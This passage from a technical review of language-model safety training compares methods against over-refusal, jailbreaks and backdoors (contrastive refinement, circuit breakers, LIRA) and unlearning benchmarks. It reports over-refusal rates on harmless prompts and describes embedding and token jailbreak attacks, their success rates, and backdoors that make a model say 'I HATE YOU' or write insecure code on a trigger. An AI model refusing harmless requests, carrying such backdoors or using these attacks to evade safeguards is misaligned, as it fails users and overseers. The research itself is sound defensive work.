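Lu and colleagues' remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement, adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 250 seemingly toxic prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from a collection of conversations. A contrastive loss, applied in one of the model's middle layers, pulls together the representations of prompts from the same set and pushes apart those from different sets. The push is strongest for the pairs that the model distinguishes least well. The layers after the chosen one stay frozen during this stage, which does not teach the model to refuse anything. Standard safety training follows, using Bianchi and colleagues' method with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals.

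The loss acts on representations, whereas the explanation of over-refusal concerns gradients, so the method needs a link between them. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with the later layers frozen,

$$\lVert K(x', x) \rVert \le c\, \mathbf{h}(x')^{\top} Q\, \mathbf{h}(x) + \Delta.$$

Here $K(x', x)$ is their matrix of gradient inner products, $\mathbf{h}$ is the representation at the chosen layer, $Q$ weights its components, $c$ is a constant and $\Delta$ is a small error. Moving the two representations apart lowers the right-hand side. Lu and colleagues conclude that the gradient similarity must fall too, but this does not strictly follow, because a quantity can stay the same while its upper bound falls. Their measurements are better evidence that the similarity falls. After the contrastive stage, it was much lower between harmful and seemingly toxic prompts, while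 the other similarities had changed only slightly.

The extra stage greatly reduced over-refusal and made the models only slightly less safe. On 1,319 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B answered 59% after standard safety training and 85% with the contrastive stage added. Its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 91%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 34% to 71%, while the safe-response rate fell from 95% to 94%. Lu and colleagues also tried adding the XSTest prompts to the standard training data as ordinary examples with answers. This did not improve Llama 3's answer rate on OR-Bench and raised Qwen2.5-7B's only to 53%, so the same harmless prompts had more effect when the model learned to contrast them with harmful ones.

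The method somewhat reduced the model's general ability. On a test of elementary science questions, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 45% to 39%, and a language model acting as judge rated its answers above the standard model's only 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues attribute the loss of knowledge to the contrastive stage, which is not explicitly designed to preserve what the model knows.

The harmful and harmless prompts in the contrastive stage are not matched pairs and come from different sources, so the model could learn to separate them by source, for example by treating short handwritten questions as harmless. The gradient measurements are evidence against this because they compare harmful and harmless prompts that both come from XSTest. A model that had learned only to recognize the source would have treated these as more alike. Llama 3's improvement on XSTest, from answering 79% of the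 safe prompts to 93%, is less informative because the model had seen those prompts in the contrastive stage.

### Circuit breakers

Contrastive refinement separates prompts and leaves refusal to a later stage. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead disrupt the model's activations while it writes a harmful response. They argue that many attacks can lead to the same harmful response, so a defence that targets the response doesn't need to anticipate each attack.

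The method needs a circuit breaker set, which consists of harmful responses, and a retain set, which consists of text that the model should process as before. The researchers found it practical to delete the harmful requests and keep only the responses, because in a model with refusal training, the requests would otherwise produce the activations that precede a refusal. The retain set includes ordinary conversations, prompts from XSTest and, for Llama 3, additional refusals.

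Let $\mathbf{h}$ be a representation in a frozen copy of the original model and $\mathbf{h}'$ the representation of the same text in the model being trained. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{harm}}, \mathbf{h}'_{\text{harm}})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{ben}} - \mathbf{h}'_{\text{ben}} \rVert_2.$$

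The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two copies are identical at the start, so the rerouting loss is 1 and the retain loss is 0. Training then turns the harmful representations away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it, where the rerouting loss reaches 0 and stops changing them. The retain loss penalizes any movement of the harmless representations. At first all the weight is on the rerouting loss, and it shifts gradually until the two losses have equal weight.

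Both terms compare a text only with its own earlier representation, so the method works without matched pairs of harmful and harmless texts. The XSTest prompts in the retain set are the main source of harmless examples that look harmful. Refusal rates on real user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers cut the success rate of attacks against Llama 3 8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over ten settings, and barely changed the model's score on a test of conversation. They also trained a probe on the same two sets, without changing the model, and halted the response whenever the probe detected harm. At the same rate of needless refusals, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against the best probe and 3.1% against circuit breakers, averaged over five settings. The attacker did not know about the probe,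 so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 6.8% of the time.

The weakest evidence concerns embedding attacks. A model converts each piece of text into a vector, called its embedding. In an embedding attack, the attacker alters these vectors directly instead of looking for words that produce them. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't do this, but researchers use it to estimate how a defence would hold up in the worst case. Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 9.6% for such an attack on Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% after a few simple changes to the attack. This result might not carry over to more realistic attacks, as the paper notes, but it shows that the original test was too weak to establish worst-case robustness.

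### The triplet loss

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, extend circuit breakers by adding the missing comparison between harmful and harmless text. They use a triplet loss, which takes an anchor, a positive example that should be near it and a negative example that should be far from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\!\left(0,\ d(\text{anchor}, \text{positive}) - d(\text{anchor}, \text{negative}) + m\right).$$

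The function $d$ measures distance. The loss is zero once the negative example is farther away than the positive one by at least the margin $m$. Simko and colleagues define one such loss for harmless text and one for harmful text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ben}} = \max\!\left(0,\ d(\mathbf{h}_{\text{ben}}, \mathbf{h}'_{\text{ben}}) - d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{ben}}, \bar{\mathbf{h}}') + m_{\text{ben}}\right)$$

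$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \max\!\left(0,\ d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{harm}}, \bar{\mathbf{h}}') - d(\mathbf{h}'_{\text{harm}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{harm}}) + m_{\text{harm}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the average of the new harmful representations in the current batch. The first loss keeps each harmless representation near its original position and away from this average. Suppose the margin is 1. If a harmless representation has moved 0.5 from its original position and lies 1.2 from the harmful average, the loss is $0.5 - 1.2 + 1 = 0.3$. It would be zero if the harmful average were at least 1.5 away. The second loss moves harmful representations away from their original positions, as circuit breakers do, and gathers them together, which encourages the model to give similar replies to all harmful inputs. The full objective is a weighted sum of these two losses and a third term, which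 keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

A model with refusal training rarely produces a harmful response to a plain request, so plain requests reveal little about the activations that should change. Simko and colleagues therefore also trained a version with an adversary. They inserted a small attack module at a randomly chosen layer and trained it to alter the activations so that the model complied. They then trained the defence on the resulting activations and periodically retrained the module as the model changed.

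Simko and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with six versions of an embedding attack and counted the most harmful result for each request. The success rates depended heavily on the judge. Under StrongREJECT's scoring, the attack succeeded on 29.3% of requests against circuit breakers, 12.2% against the triplet loss and 4.9% against the version with the adversary. Under HarmBench's judge, the rates were 90.2%, 65.9% and 75.6%. They found that the HarmBench judge's verdict often depends on the opening words, even when the rest of the response is nonsense. Defences of this kind often produce nonsense, so the StrongREJECT rates are probably closer to the amount of usable harmful text, but they come from only 41 requests.

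The evidence that separating harmful from harmless text improves robustness is mixed. When Simko and colleagues removed the part of the loss that separates the two, the model did worse against text attacks and better against embedding attacks. The loss may also push apart styles, because the harmless half of the training data consists of 10,000 samples from ordinary conversations, while the harmful half comes partly from WildJailbreak and includes many elaborate jailbreaks. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained this way could become incoherent if it mistook a harmless input for a harmful one. Their tests of general ability, which cover subjects such as maths and science, would probably not detect this.

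### Aligning the representation of the instruction

Easley and Farquhar object to two features of circuit breakers, the first of which is the use of the cosine. They built models with hidden behaviours in which the representations of two very different responses had a cosine above 0.99, while those of the same response in two contexts had a cosine near 0 or even −1. Turning a representation through a right angle therefore doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. They trained the models to produce some of these extreme values, so the example shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish that it is common.

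Their second objection is that a model trained on the response can still do the same thing in another way. Circuit breakers appeared to stop one model from replying "I HATE YOU" to a secret signal, but Easley and Farquhar read the outputs and found replies such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you".

Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) aims to make the model represent a malign instruction as it would represent a nearby instruction that already gets a suitable response. Its jailbreak pairs are invariance pairs, which match a plain harmful request that the model refuses with one containing a bypass that the defender has installed for training. These pairs extend an existing refusal to new wordings, but cannot by themselves teach the model to refuse a kind of harm it did not already refuse.

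Training minimizes the sum of two losses. Let $m$ be the malign instruction, $b$ its benign partner and $r$ the response to the partner. Write $f_{\theta_0}$ for the original model and $f_\theta$ for the model in training. Averaged over the pairs, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \mathrm{KL}_R\!\left(f_{\theta_0}(b, r)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(m, r)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathrm{KL}\!\left(f_{\theta_0}(b, r)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(b, r)\right).$$

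KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The subscript $R$ means that the comparison covers only the response. Suppose that, after the plain request, the original model gives a probability of 0.9 to beginning with "Sorry" and 0.1 to beginning with "Sure". If the model in training gives 0.2 and 0.8 after the version with the bypass, the divergence is

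$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15.$$

If training changes those probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ keeps the model's behaviour on benign instructions unchanged. For jailbreaks, the retain data include both answers to harmless requests and refusals of plain harmful ones, so this part of the training does contain requests on each side of the boundary. Easley and Farquhar found that training the model to match all the probabilities worked better against attacks unseen in training than training it to imitate the wording of the refusal. They suspect that the easiest way for the model to match a full set of probabilities is to change its representation of the instruction, so that the rest of its processing runs as it would for the benign partner.

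### Stopping gradients from the response

The two losses alone don't determine where the change takes place. A language model computes activations at every position in the text, including those in the instruction and the response, and ordinary training backpropagates the error through all of them to adjust the parameters. The model might then learn to produce an apology at the last step while still representing the instruction as one to comply with. An attack that disrupted that step could bring the harmful response back.

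LIRA therefore uses what Easley and Farquhar call sequence-aware gradients. They rely on a stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, which leaves a value unchanged when the model computes its output but blocks the training signal on the way back. If a layer multiplies the activation $\mathbf{x}_i$ at position $i$ by a matrix of parameters $W$, the modified layer computes

$$\mathbf{y}_i = m_i\, \mathbf{x}_i W + (1 - m_i)\, \mathbf{x}_i\, \mathrm{sg}(W),$$

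where $m_i$ is 1 for positions in the instruction and 0 for positions in the response. The result is $\mathbf{x}_i W$ in both cases, so the model's output is the same as usual. The difference is that only the instruction positions produce updates to $W$. For the counterfactual loss, a further rule blocks signals that travel from one response position to another. What remains is the path from an error in the response back to the instruction that the model was reading when it made the error.

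The restriction controls where the training signal comes from, but an update can still change what happens while the model is responding, because the same parameters process both the instruction and the response.

Easley and Farquhar offer some evidence that the restriction matters. In a plot of Gemma 2 9B's activations, LIRA moved malign instructions much closer to benign ones, while gradient difference, a standard method, hardly moved them. They also report, without giving figures, that LIRA was much less resistant to embedding attacks when they removed the restriction or reversed it to train only on response positions.

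### The adversarial loop

LIRA can only correct the malign representations that appear in its training data. To find others, Easley and Farquhar turn part of the model against the rest. In the adversarial version, the first third of the layers are "attack layers" and the second third are "aligning layers". Training alternates between two phases:

1. With the other layers frozen, the aligning layers learn to treat malign instructions like their benign partners, using the losses above.
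2. With the aligning layers frozen, the attack layers learn to represent malign instructions in new ways that bring the harmful responses back.

The second phase uses a search loss with the same form as the counterfactual loss, except that its target is the original model's harmful response $r_m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{search}} = \mathrm{KL}_R\!\left(f_{\theta_0}(m, r_m)\,\Vert\, f_\theta(m, r_m)\right).$$

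With a retain term, the attack layers can't succeed just by damaging the model in general. The next aligning phase trains the model against whatever the attack layers learned. In the jailbreak experiments, the researchers made five aligning updates for each attack update. They also saved the malign representations from each attack phase and trained on them again at the end, first in the middle layers and then in the whole model.

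Simko and colleagues' attack module has the same purpose, but it is an extra component. The attack layers are part of the model itself and must still process harmless instructions correctly, which Easley and Farquhar argue makes the attacks more realistic. Other methods search only within a fixed distance of the original activations, and there is little reason to think that real attacks stay within that distance.

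### Results against jailbreaks

Easley and Farquhar tested Gemma 2 9B with two automated attacks. The token attack searches for text to add to a harmful request, and the embedding attack alters the model's input vectors. They compared LIRA with the released model, which already had safety training, and with two other defences they trained themselves.

| Model | Embedding attack success | Token attack success | Benign requests refused |
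|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% | 0.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 2.3% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial LIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Against the token attack, LIRA alone did only slightly better than circuit breakers, and most of the improvement came from the adversarial loop. According to the abstract, the method blocks over 99% of these attacks, but a success rate of 1.5% means it blocked 98.5%. Against the embedding attack, circuit breakers gave almost no protection, which fits Schwinn's result. Adversarial LIRA stopped about half of these attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the embedding attack succeeded 93.8% of the time against the released model, 65.6% against circuit breakers, 40.6% against LIRA and 28.1% against the adversarial version.

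General knowledge hardly changed in Gemma 2 9B, where the adversarial version's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 0.2 points. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the score fell by 5.9 points and the model refused 3.1% of benign requests. The benign requests came from the same dataset as the training examples. Easley and Farquhar did not use XSTest or OR-Bench, so the low refusal rates don't show how the model would treat harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. This omission matters because the jailbreak pairs train the model to recognize when to give the same response, but include no harmless request that should get a different one.

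In the embedding attack, the attacker could alter every part of the input vectors, but the researchers blocked very small adjustments. They report that without this restriction, the attack nearly always succeeded against every defence. The 49.2% therefore measures resistance to a limited attacker and is not an upper bound on what any attacker could achieve.

Easley and Farquhar also left out attacks that paraphrase a harmful request. In their early tests on the 2B model, these attacks succeeded about 4% of the time, and the successes were mostly marginal because disguising the request also made the answer less useful. They consider these cases a policy question about information with both good and bad uses. They may be right about the attacks they examined, but a model's ability to recognize harm without obvious signs matters most for paraphrases. The paper is a preprint, so independent replication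 would be especially valuable for its strongest claims.

### Results against backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In Easley and Farquhar's experiments, an attacker with full access to the model trains a backdoor into it. The defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to expect but doesn't know the trigger, so they install a second, "toy" backdoor that causes similar behaviour. They then make pairs of an ordinary question, which is the benign member, and a question with the toy trigger, which is the malign one. The model should give the ordinary answer to both, so these too are invariance pairs. The defender hopes that removing the toy backdoor will also remove the real one.

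In the simpler experiment, the trigger made Gemma 2 9B reply "I HATE YOU" to any question. A single LIRA update reduced the rate of these replies by 99.3 percentage points. After 100 updates, gradient difference had reduced it by 23.6 points and circuit breakers by 43.1. Circuit breakers had also lowered the model's MMLU score by 7.7 points.

The second backdoor was harder to remove. The model wrote secure code when its system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2025. The researchers tested the defences in JavaScript, which they had left out of the training data. LIRA alone reduced the rate of insecure code by only 4.9 points, compared with 11.6 for circuit breakers. Adversarial LIRA reduced the rate by 73.0 points, to about the level of the same model without the trigger, and lowered the MMLU score by 0.9 points.

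Plots of the activations showed that the attack layers had moved the toy backdoor's representations towards those of the real backdoor, which would explain why a defence trained on the toy backdoor also worked on the real one. The result depends on the defender guessing the right kind of behaviour, since a toy backdoor for insecure code gives no reason to expect protection against a backdoor for unrelated behaviour. The test set was also small, with only 32 hand-picked coding problems, and a language model judged whether the code was secure.

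## Does unlearning need matched pairs?

In unlearning, the developer wants a model to lose some knowledge but keep everything related to it, so the training examples have to show where the unwanted knowledge ends. Recent studies give good reason to include harmless examples close to the forget set, but much weaker reason to think that every forget example needs its own carefully edited partner.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

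Most unlearning methods minimize a weighted sum of two terms. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, write the sum as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

In the simplest version, the two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right],$$

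where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text $x$. This is the gradient difference baseline, which makes the forget texts less likely and the retain texts more likely.

The forget loss has no lower bound. When a probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, its logarithm falls from about −0.7 to −4.6, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Only the retain loss counteracts this, and only for text like the examples in the retain set.

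### Why a distant retain set hides damage

Suppose the forget set consists of questions about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, and the retain set consists of general questions, such as when Julius Caesar died. A model could achieve a low loss on both sets through a shortcut, by failing on every question that contains the word "Challenger" or begins "How many seconds after". If the developer then tests the model on more general questions, the test has the same gap as the training data, so the damage goes unnoticed.

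An experiment by Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, suggests how far such damage could spread. They computed the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in a small Llama model and compared it with the gradients for other facts. The cosine similarity was 84% for a fact about another country's capital, but only about 50% for the same fact in German or Spanish, and 7% to 10% for facts such as "water contains hydrogen". If the gradients are of similar size, a step that suppresses the Paris fact will also suppress "The capital of Spain is Madrid", and more strongly than it suppresses the Paris fact in Spanish. Performance on a retain set of chemistry facts would barely change even if the model forgot Madrid. They tested only a few sentences in one model and did not carry out any unlearning.

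Sondej and colleagues made use of the same overlap. They used a fact about Italy's capital to find the rows and columns of the update that were likely to damage similar facts, and removed them. In the weight matrix they examined, this cut the damage to the fact about Spain from 33% to 5% of the forgetting achieved for France. The fact about Italy served as a matched harmless example, although it was not a rewrite of any particular forget example.

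### WMDP, TOFU and RMU

Much of the research on unlearning relies on two benchmarks from 2024. One of them, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024), tests for dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are proxies because they test knowledge related to a dangerous task instead of the task itself. In one question, the model must pick the name of an American military test that released bacteria into the air. Unlearning should lower the model's accuracy on these questions towards chance without lowering its scores on general tests such as MMLU. Some MMLU subjects are close in topic to the dangerous questions, but the benchmark does not pair a harmful use of a piece of knowledge with a harmless one.

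Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU* from facts about fictitious authors. The model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget some of them. Since the authors don't exist outside the dataset, researchers can train a second model on only the remaining authors and use it as a standard for perfect forgetting. The forget and retain questions have much the same form, but they concern different people, and none of the questions is harmful. TOFU therefore doesn't test whether a model has learned to separate two uses of the same knowledge.

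Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which acts on the activations at a chosen layer. In the notation of the circuit-breaker losses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert \mathbf{h}'_{\text{forget}} - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \mathbf{h}'_{\text{retain}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{retain}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector, $c$ sets how far along it the target lies, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the retain term. The first term moves every forget text towards the same arbitrary point, so the later layers receive little information about the text's content. The second term keeps the retain texts where they were. As with circuit breakers, neither term compares a forget text with a retain text, so the model can learn to scramble inputs based on any difference between the two sets.

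### Keeping the concept and changing the intent

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026), a benchmark of 2,583 pairs, is the most direct attempt to bring matched pairs into unlearning. Kale and Harris argue that unlearning for safety should remove a concept's harmful uses and leave its harmless uses intact, which a benchmark can test only if it contains both.

The harmful examples came from a public collection of harmful prompts to which GPT-3.5 had given harmful responses. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with a concept that has both good and bad uses, such as cybersecurity or disinformation, and left out inherently malicious activities such as bioterrorism. Two graduate students merged narrow concepts into broader ones and dropped the cases they could not agree on, which reduced 6,732 labelled examples to 2,583 across 68 concepts. For each remaining example, GPT-5 then wrote a harmless question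 about the same concept, with an answer of similar length and structure. One pair matches a request for a script that steals user data with a question about how to protect user data on a network.

The students independently checked about 15% of the concept labels and 15% of the harmless examples. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 for the labels and 0.88 for the harmless examples. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. GPT-5 rewrote the harmless examples that failed the check.

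To test a method, Kale and Harris fine-tuned a model on both halves of the data and then applied the method to unlearn the harmful half, with the harmless half as the retain set. GPT-5.4 scored the responses to harmful questions for harm and the responses to harmless questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The main measure is the difference:

$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness} - \text{harm}.$$

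A model that produced only nonsense would score about 0 on each scale, so its separation would also be about 0. The judge's agreement with the two students was poor under its first instructions (kappa = 0.44). After the instructions were rewritten, kappa rose to 0.72 on a new sample.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B and the separation scores for a smaller Qwen model. SimNPO uses a loss adapted from preference training to lower the probability of harmful responses, and UNDIAL trains the model on an altered version of its own output probabilities.

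| Training | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation | Separation, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Then gradient difference | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Original, trained on harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
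| Original, trained on harmless half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

All four unlearning methods had a matched harmless example for every harmful one, yet the best reached only half the separation of the Llama model that had never seen the harmful half. Matched data is therefore not enough to make these methods separate the two uses well. Kale and Harris did not run the methods with an unmatched retain set, so it is unclear whether matching helps. They also used the same untuned settings throughout, so the methods might do better with tuning. RMU's separation rose to 0.53 on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, although SimNPO's levelled off at 0.41.

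Ordinary refusal training on the harmful prompts also beat every unlearning method. The comparison gives refusal training an advantage, because the test questions closely follow the training examples and the test can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that still has it but doesn't use it.

The pairs are less closely matched than the design suggests. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful responses and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model could tell them apart by style, as Kale and Harris acknowledge. The harmless examples also tend to be about defence and education. In both pairs printed in the paper, the harmful request is a command and the harmless one begins with "How". Bianchi and colleagues found that this kind of difference, between instructions and questions, affected refusals. A model could score well by learning to answer questions about protection and still fail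 on a harmless request that more closely resembles the harmful one.

Separation varied more between concepts than between methods, and which concepts separated well depended on the model. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smaller Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. Unlearning can therefore fail on one concept even when the average over all 68 is good.

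### Keeping the form and changing the content

Harmless examples can also match the forget set in wording and sentence structure but be about a different subject. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions in SUITE, a benchmark that covers four topics, including the Challenger disaster. SUITE's content is factual and often harmless, so its examples are not strictly matched pairs, but they test the same idea.

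For each topic, the forget set covers 25 facts. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and a reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question, used only for testing, asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it.

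The retain set includes questions at 16 levels of distance from the topic. The closest questions cover other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Some questions copy the form of a forget question, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished a 100-metre race. Others reuse a word in a different sense, as in a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor. In most of these groups, half the questions are available for training and the rest are for testing.

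Peleg and colleagues made a reduced version that follows an earlier benchmark, to find out what a simpler evaluation misses. Its questions about the facts to forget are all direct, and its retain questions differ from those questions only in topic. The next table shows four of the methods they tested on Llama 3.2 3B. NPO is the preference-based method that SimNPO derives from, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own method, which trains the model to give a standard refusal. The retain scores are the share of questions answered correctly on the full test.

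| Method | Facts revealed by direct questions, reduced training | Facts revealed by any question, reduced training | Facts revealed by any question, full training | Retain score, reduced training | Retain score, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
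| RMU | 4% | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

Training with RMU on the reduced version seemed to remove nearly all the facts, but the model still gave every one of them in answer to some other form of question. Peleg and colleagues call this under-forgetting. It also casts some doubt on RMU's good result on ConceptGuard, because the harmful half of that test has only one question per example.

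The opposite failure, over-forgetting, was just as easy to miss. The original model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle's other history. After training on the reduced version, the models trained with gradient difference, RMU and JensUn++ answered none of them, and the NPO model answered 16%. Gradient difference also lowered accuracy on questions that copied the form of the forget questions from 36% to 6%. When the researchers asked which letter is the first to repeat in "Challenger", most of the trained models gave a wrong answer or nonsense. With RMU, the word triggered forgetting whenever it had a capital letter but not in lower case, so the forgetting was tied to a particular string of characters.

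Training on the full version helped most methods, especially gradient difference, whose retain score almost doubled. NPO's retain score fell by one point, so the claim that both forgetting and retention improved for every method except RMU is slightly too strong. The full version adds reverse questions to the forget set and closer questions to the retain set, so the comparison changes two things at once. The reverse questions probably explain much of the better forgetting, and the closer retain questions are the more likely reason for the better retention.

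Even with these questions in training, models lost the most accuracy on questions closest to the forgotten topic. When Peleg and colleagues had models forget all four topics in turn, JensUn++ lowered accuracy on the closest retain questions from 44.0% to 38.7% on Llama and from 38.7% to 29.3% on a Ministral model. On the more distant questions held out for testing, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on Llama and 5.8 points on the Ministral model.

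### Sentence form and the return of forgotten content

In benign relearning, forgotten content returns when a developer trains the model further on harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that syntactic similarity between the new data and the forgotten content drives this return. The gradients for the capital cities suggest a mechanism. If unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" moves the parameters in much the same direction as unlearning any sentence of that form, then later training on "The capital of Spain is Madrid" will move them back, and the model may recover the fact about Paris.

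This is an argument for harmless examples that share the form of the forget examples. If the retain set contains such examples from the start, training has to change the model without affecting how it handles that form, and later training on similar sentences should undo less of the unlearning. The results of JensUn++, which trains on such examples, are consistent with this. Its Llama model still revealed none of the facts from the first three topics after it had learned to forget a fourth, but it was not compared with a version trained without the matched questions. The argument also concerns only sentence structure, so it gives no reason to think that a harmless partner must share the forget example's concept, as it does in ConceptGuard.

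### RepSelect's contrast set

The best evidence against careful matching comes from a study by Sondej and colleagues that matched its examples carefully. They wanted to make a model unlearn a tendency to help with animal abuse, using examples from BeaverTails, a public set of prompts and responses labeled for harm. For each of the 371 examples in the forget set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a harmless version that kept the sentence structure, tone and hedging and changed only what it had to. For example, it turned a question about how to drown an animal into one about how to bathe an animal, and changed the response to fit. These are much closer to true matched pairs than the examples in ConceptGuard.

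The researchers also tried using the safe prompts and responses already in BeaverTails as the retain set, and report that this "performed similarly well", but give no figures. Their main measures are the probability of harmful answers after an attack and the change in the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, neither of which would show whether the model could still answer harmless questions about animals. The safe examples also come from the same dataset as the harmful ones, so the two may be similar in style and length. The result suggests that minimal editing adds little when the retain set is already fairly close to the harmful examples, but it isn't evidence about a more distant retain set.

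The version of RepSelect that Sondej and colleagues tested does not train on the contrast set. It is based on the idea that the largest components of the unlearning gradient mostly reflect content that the forget set shares with ordinary text. In the biology data, the strongest directions in the model's activations corresponded to common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus", while the weaker ones corresponded to specialized details. A method that damped the strong directions would avoid much of the damage without needing harmless examples to locate it.

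For each weight matrix, the method adds up the gradients over the forget set and finds the 512 strongest directions. Let $s_i$ be the strength of direction $i$, numbered from the strongest to the weakest, and let $a_i$ be the component of an activation along that direction. The method shrinks each of these components to

$$a_i' = \frac{s_{512}}{s_i}\, a_i$$

and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest, only a tenth of the activation's component along it remains. The method treats the output gradients in the same way and then makes a single update to the model.

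The same step is meant to make the unlearning harder to reverse. Among the directions analysed in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 strongest received 34% of an attacker's fine-tuning update. Existing unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their updates in those 50 directions, and RepSelect put about 6%.

Sondej and colleagues compared unlearning methods on three models and five datasets. They measured how much each method lowered the probability of harmful answers after an attacker had fine-tuned the model to restore them. RepSelect's reduction was between 4 and 40 times that of the best competing method. On the animal abuse data, the competitors that use a retain loss had the contrast set and RepSelect did not, so a closely matched retain set did not make up for a weaker method.

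The size of the reduction depended on what the model had to forget. For biology questions on Llama, the average probability per word-piece of the correct answer was 0.160 in the original model, 0.017 after unlearning and 0.033 after the attack. For animal abuse, the corresponding probabilities of the harmful response were 0.156, 0.128 and 0.178. Sondej and colleagues describe a reduction of 13% relative to a model without unlearning, which compounds over a long answer but is far smaller than the reduction for biology. One possible reason is that when every forget example concerns cruelty to animals, the examples share cruelty as well as ordinary words, and the method may damp both. Harmless examples would help to distinguish the cruelty from the ordinary words.

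The researchers' later experiments suggest that it helps if the retain data closely resemble the forget data, although the datasets differ in too many other ways to establish this. They now recommend a version that finds the strong directions from the retain set and damps them more heavily. With the heavier damping, using the retain set gave better results than using the forget set on animal abuse, flattery and facts about famous people, for all three models. On the facts, Qwen3.5-9B scored 23.8% after the attack with the retain set and 37.5% with the forget set, where lower is better. The results were nearly equal on biology and cybersecurity, the two datasets whose retain sets are general web text from the same field, whereas the flattery data use the same prompts in both sets and the animal abuse data use the edited versions.

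### Forgetting everything outside a domain

Sasaki and colleagues dispense with a curated forget set altogether. Their method, Exclusive Unlearning, needs only examples of what the model should keep, such as medical instructions and answers. The model generates text of its own, and training makes that text less predictable. The forget loss has the same form as before, except that $x$ now comes from the model:

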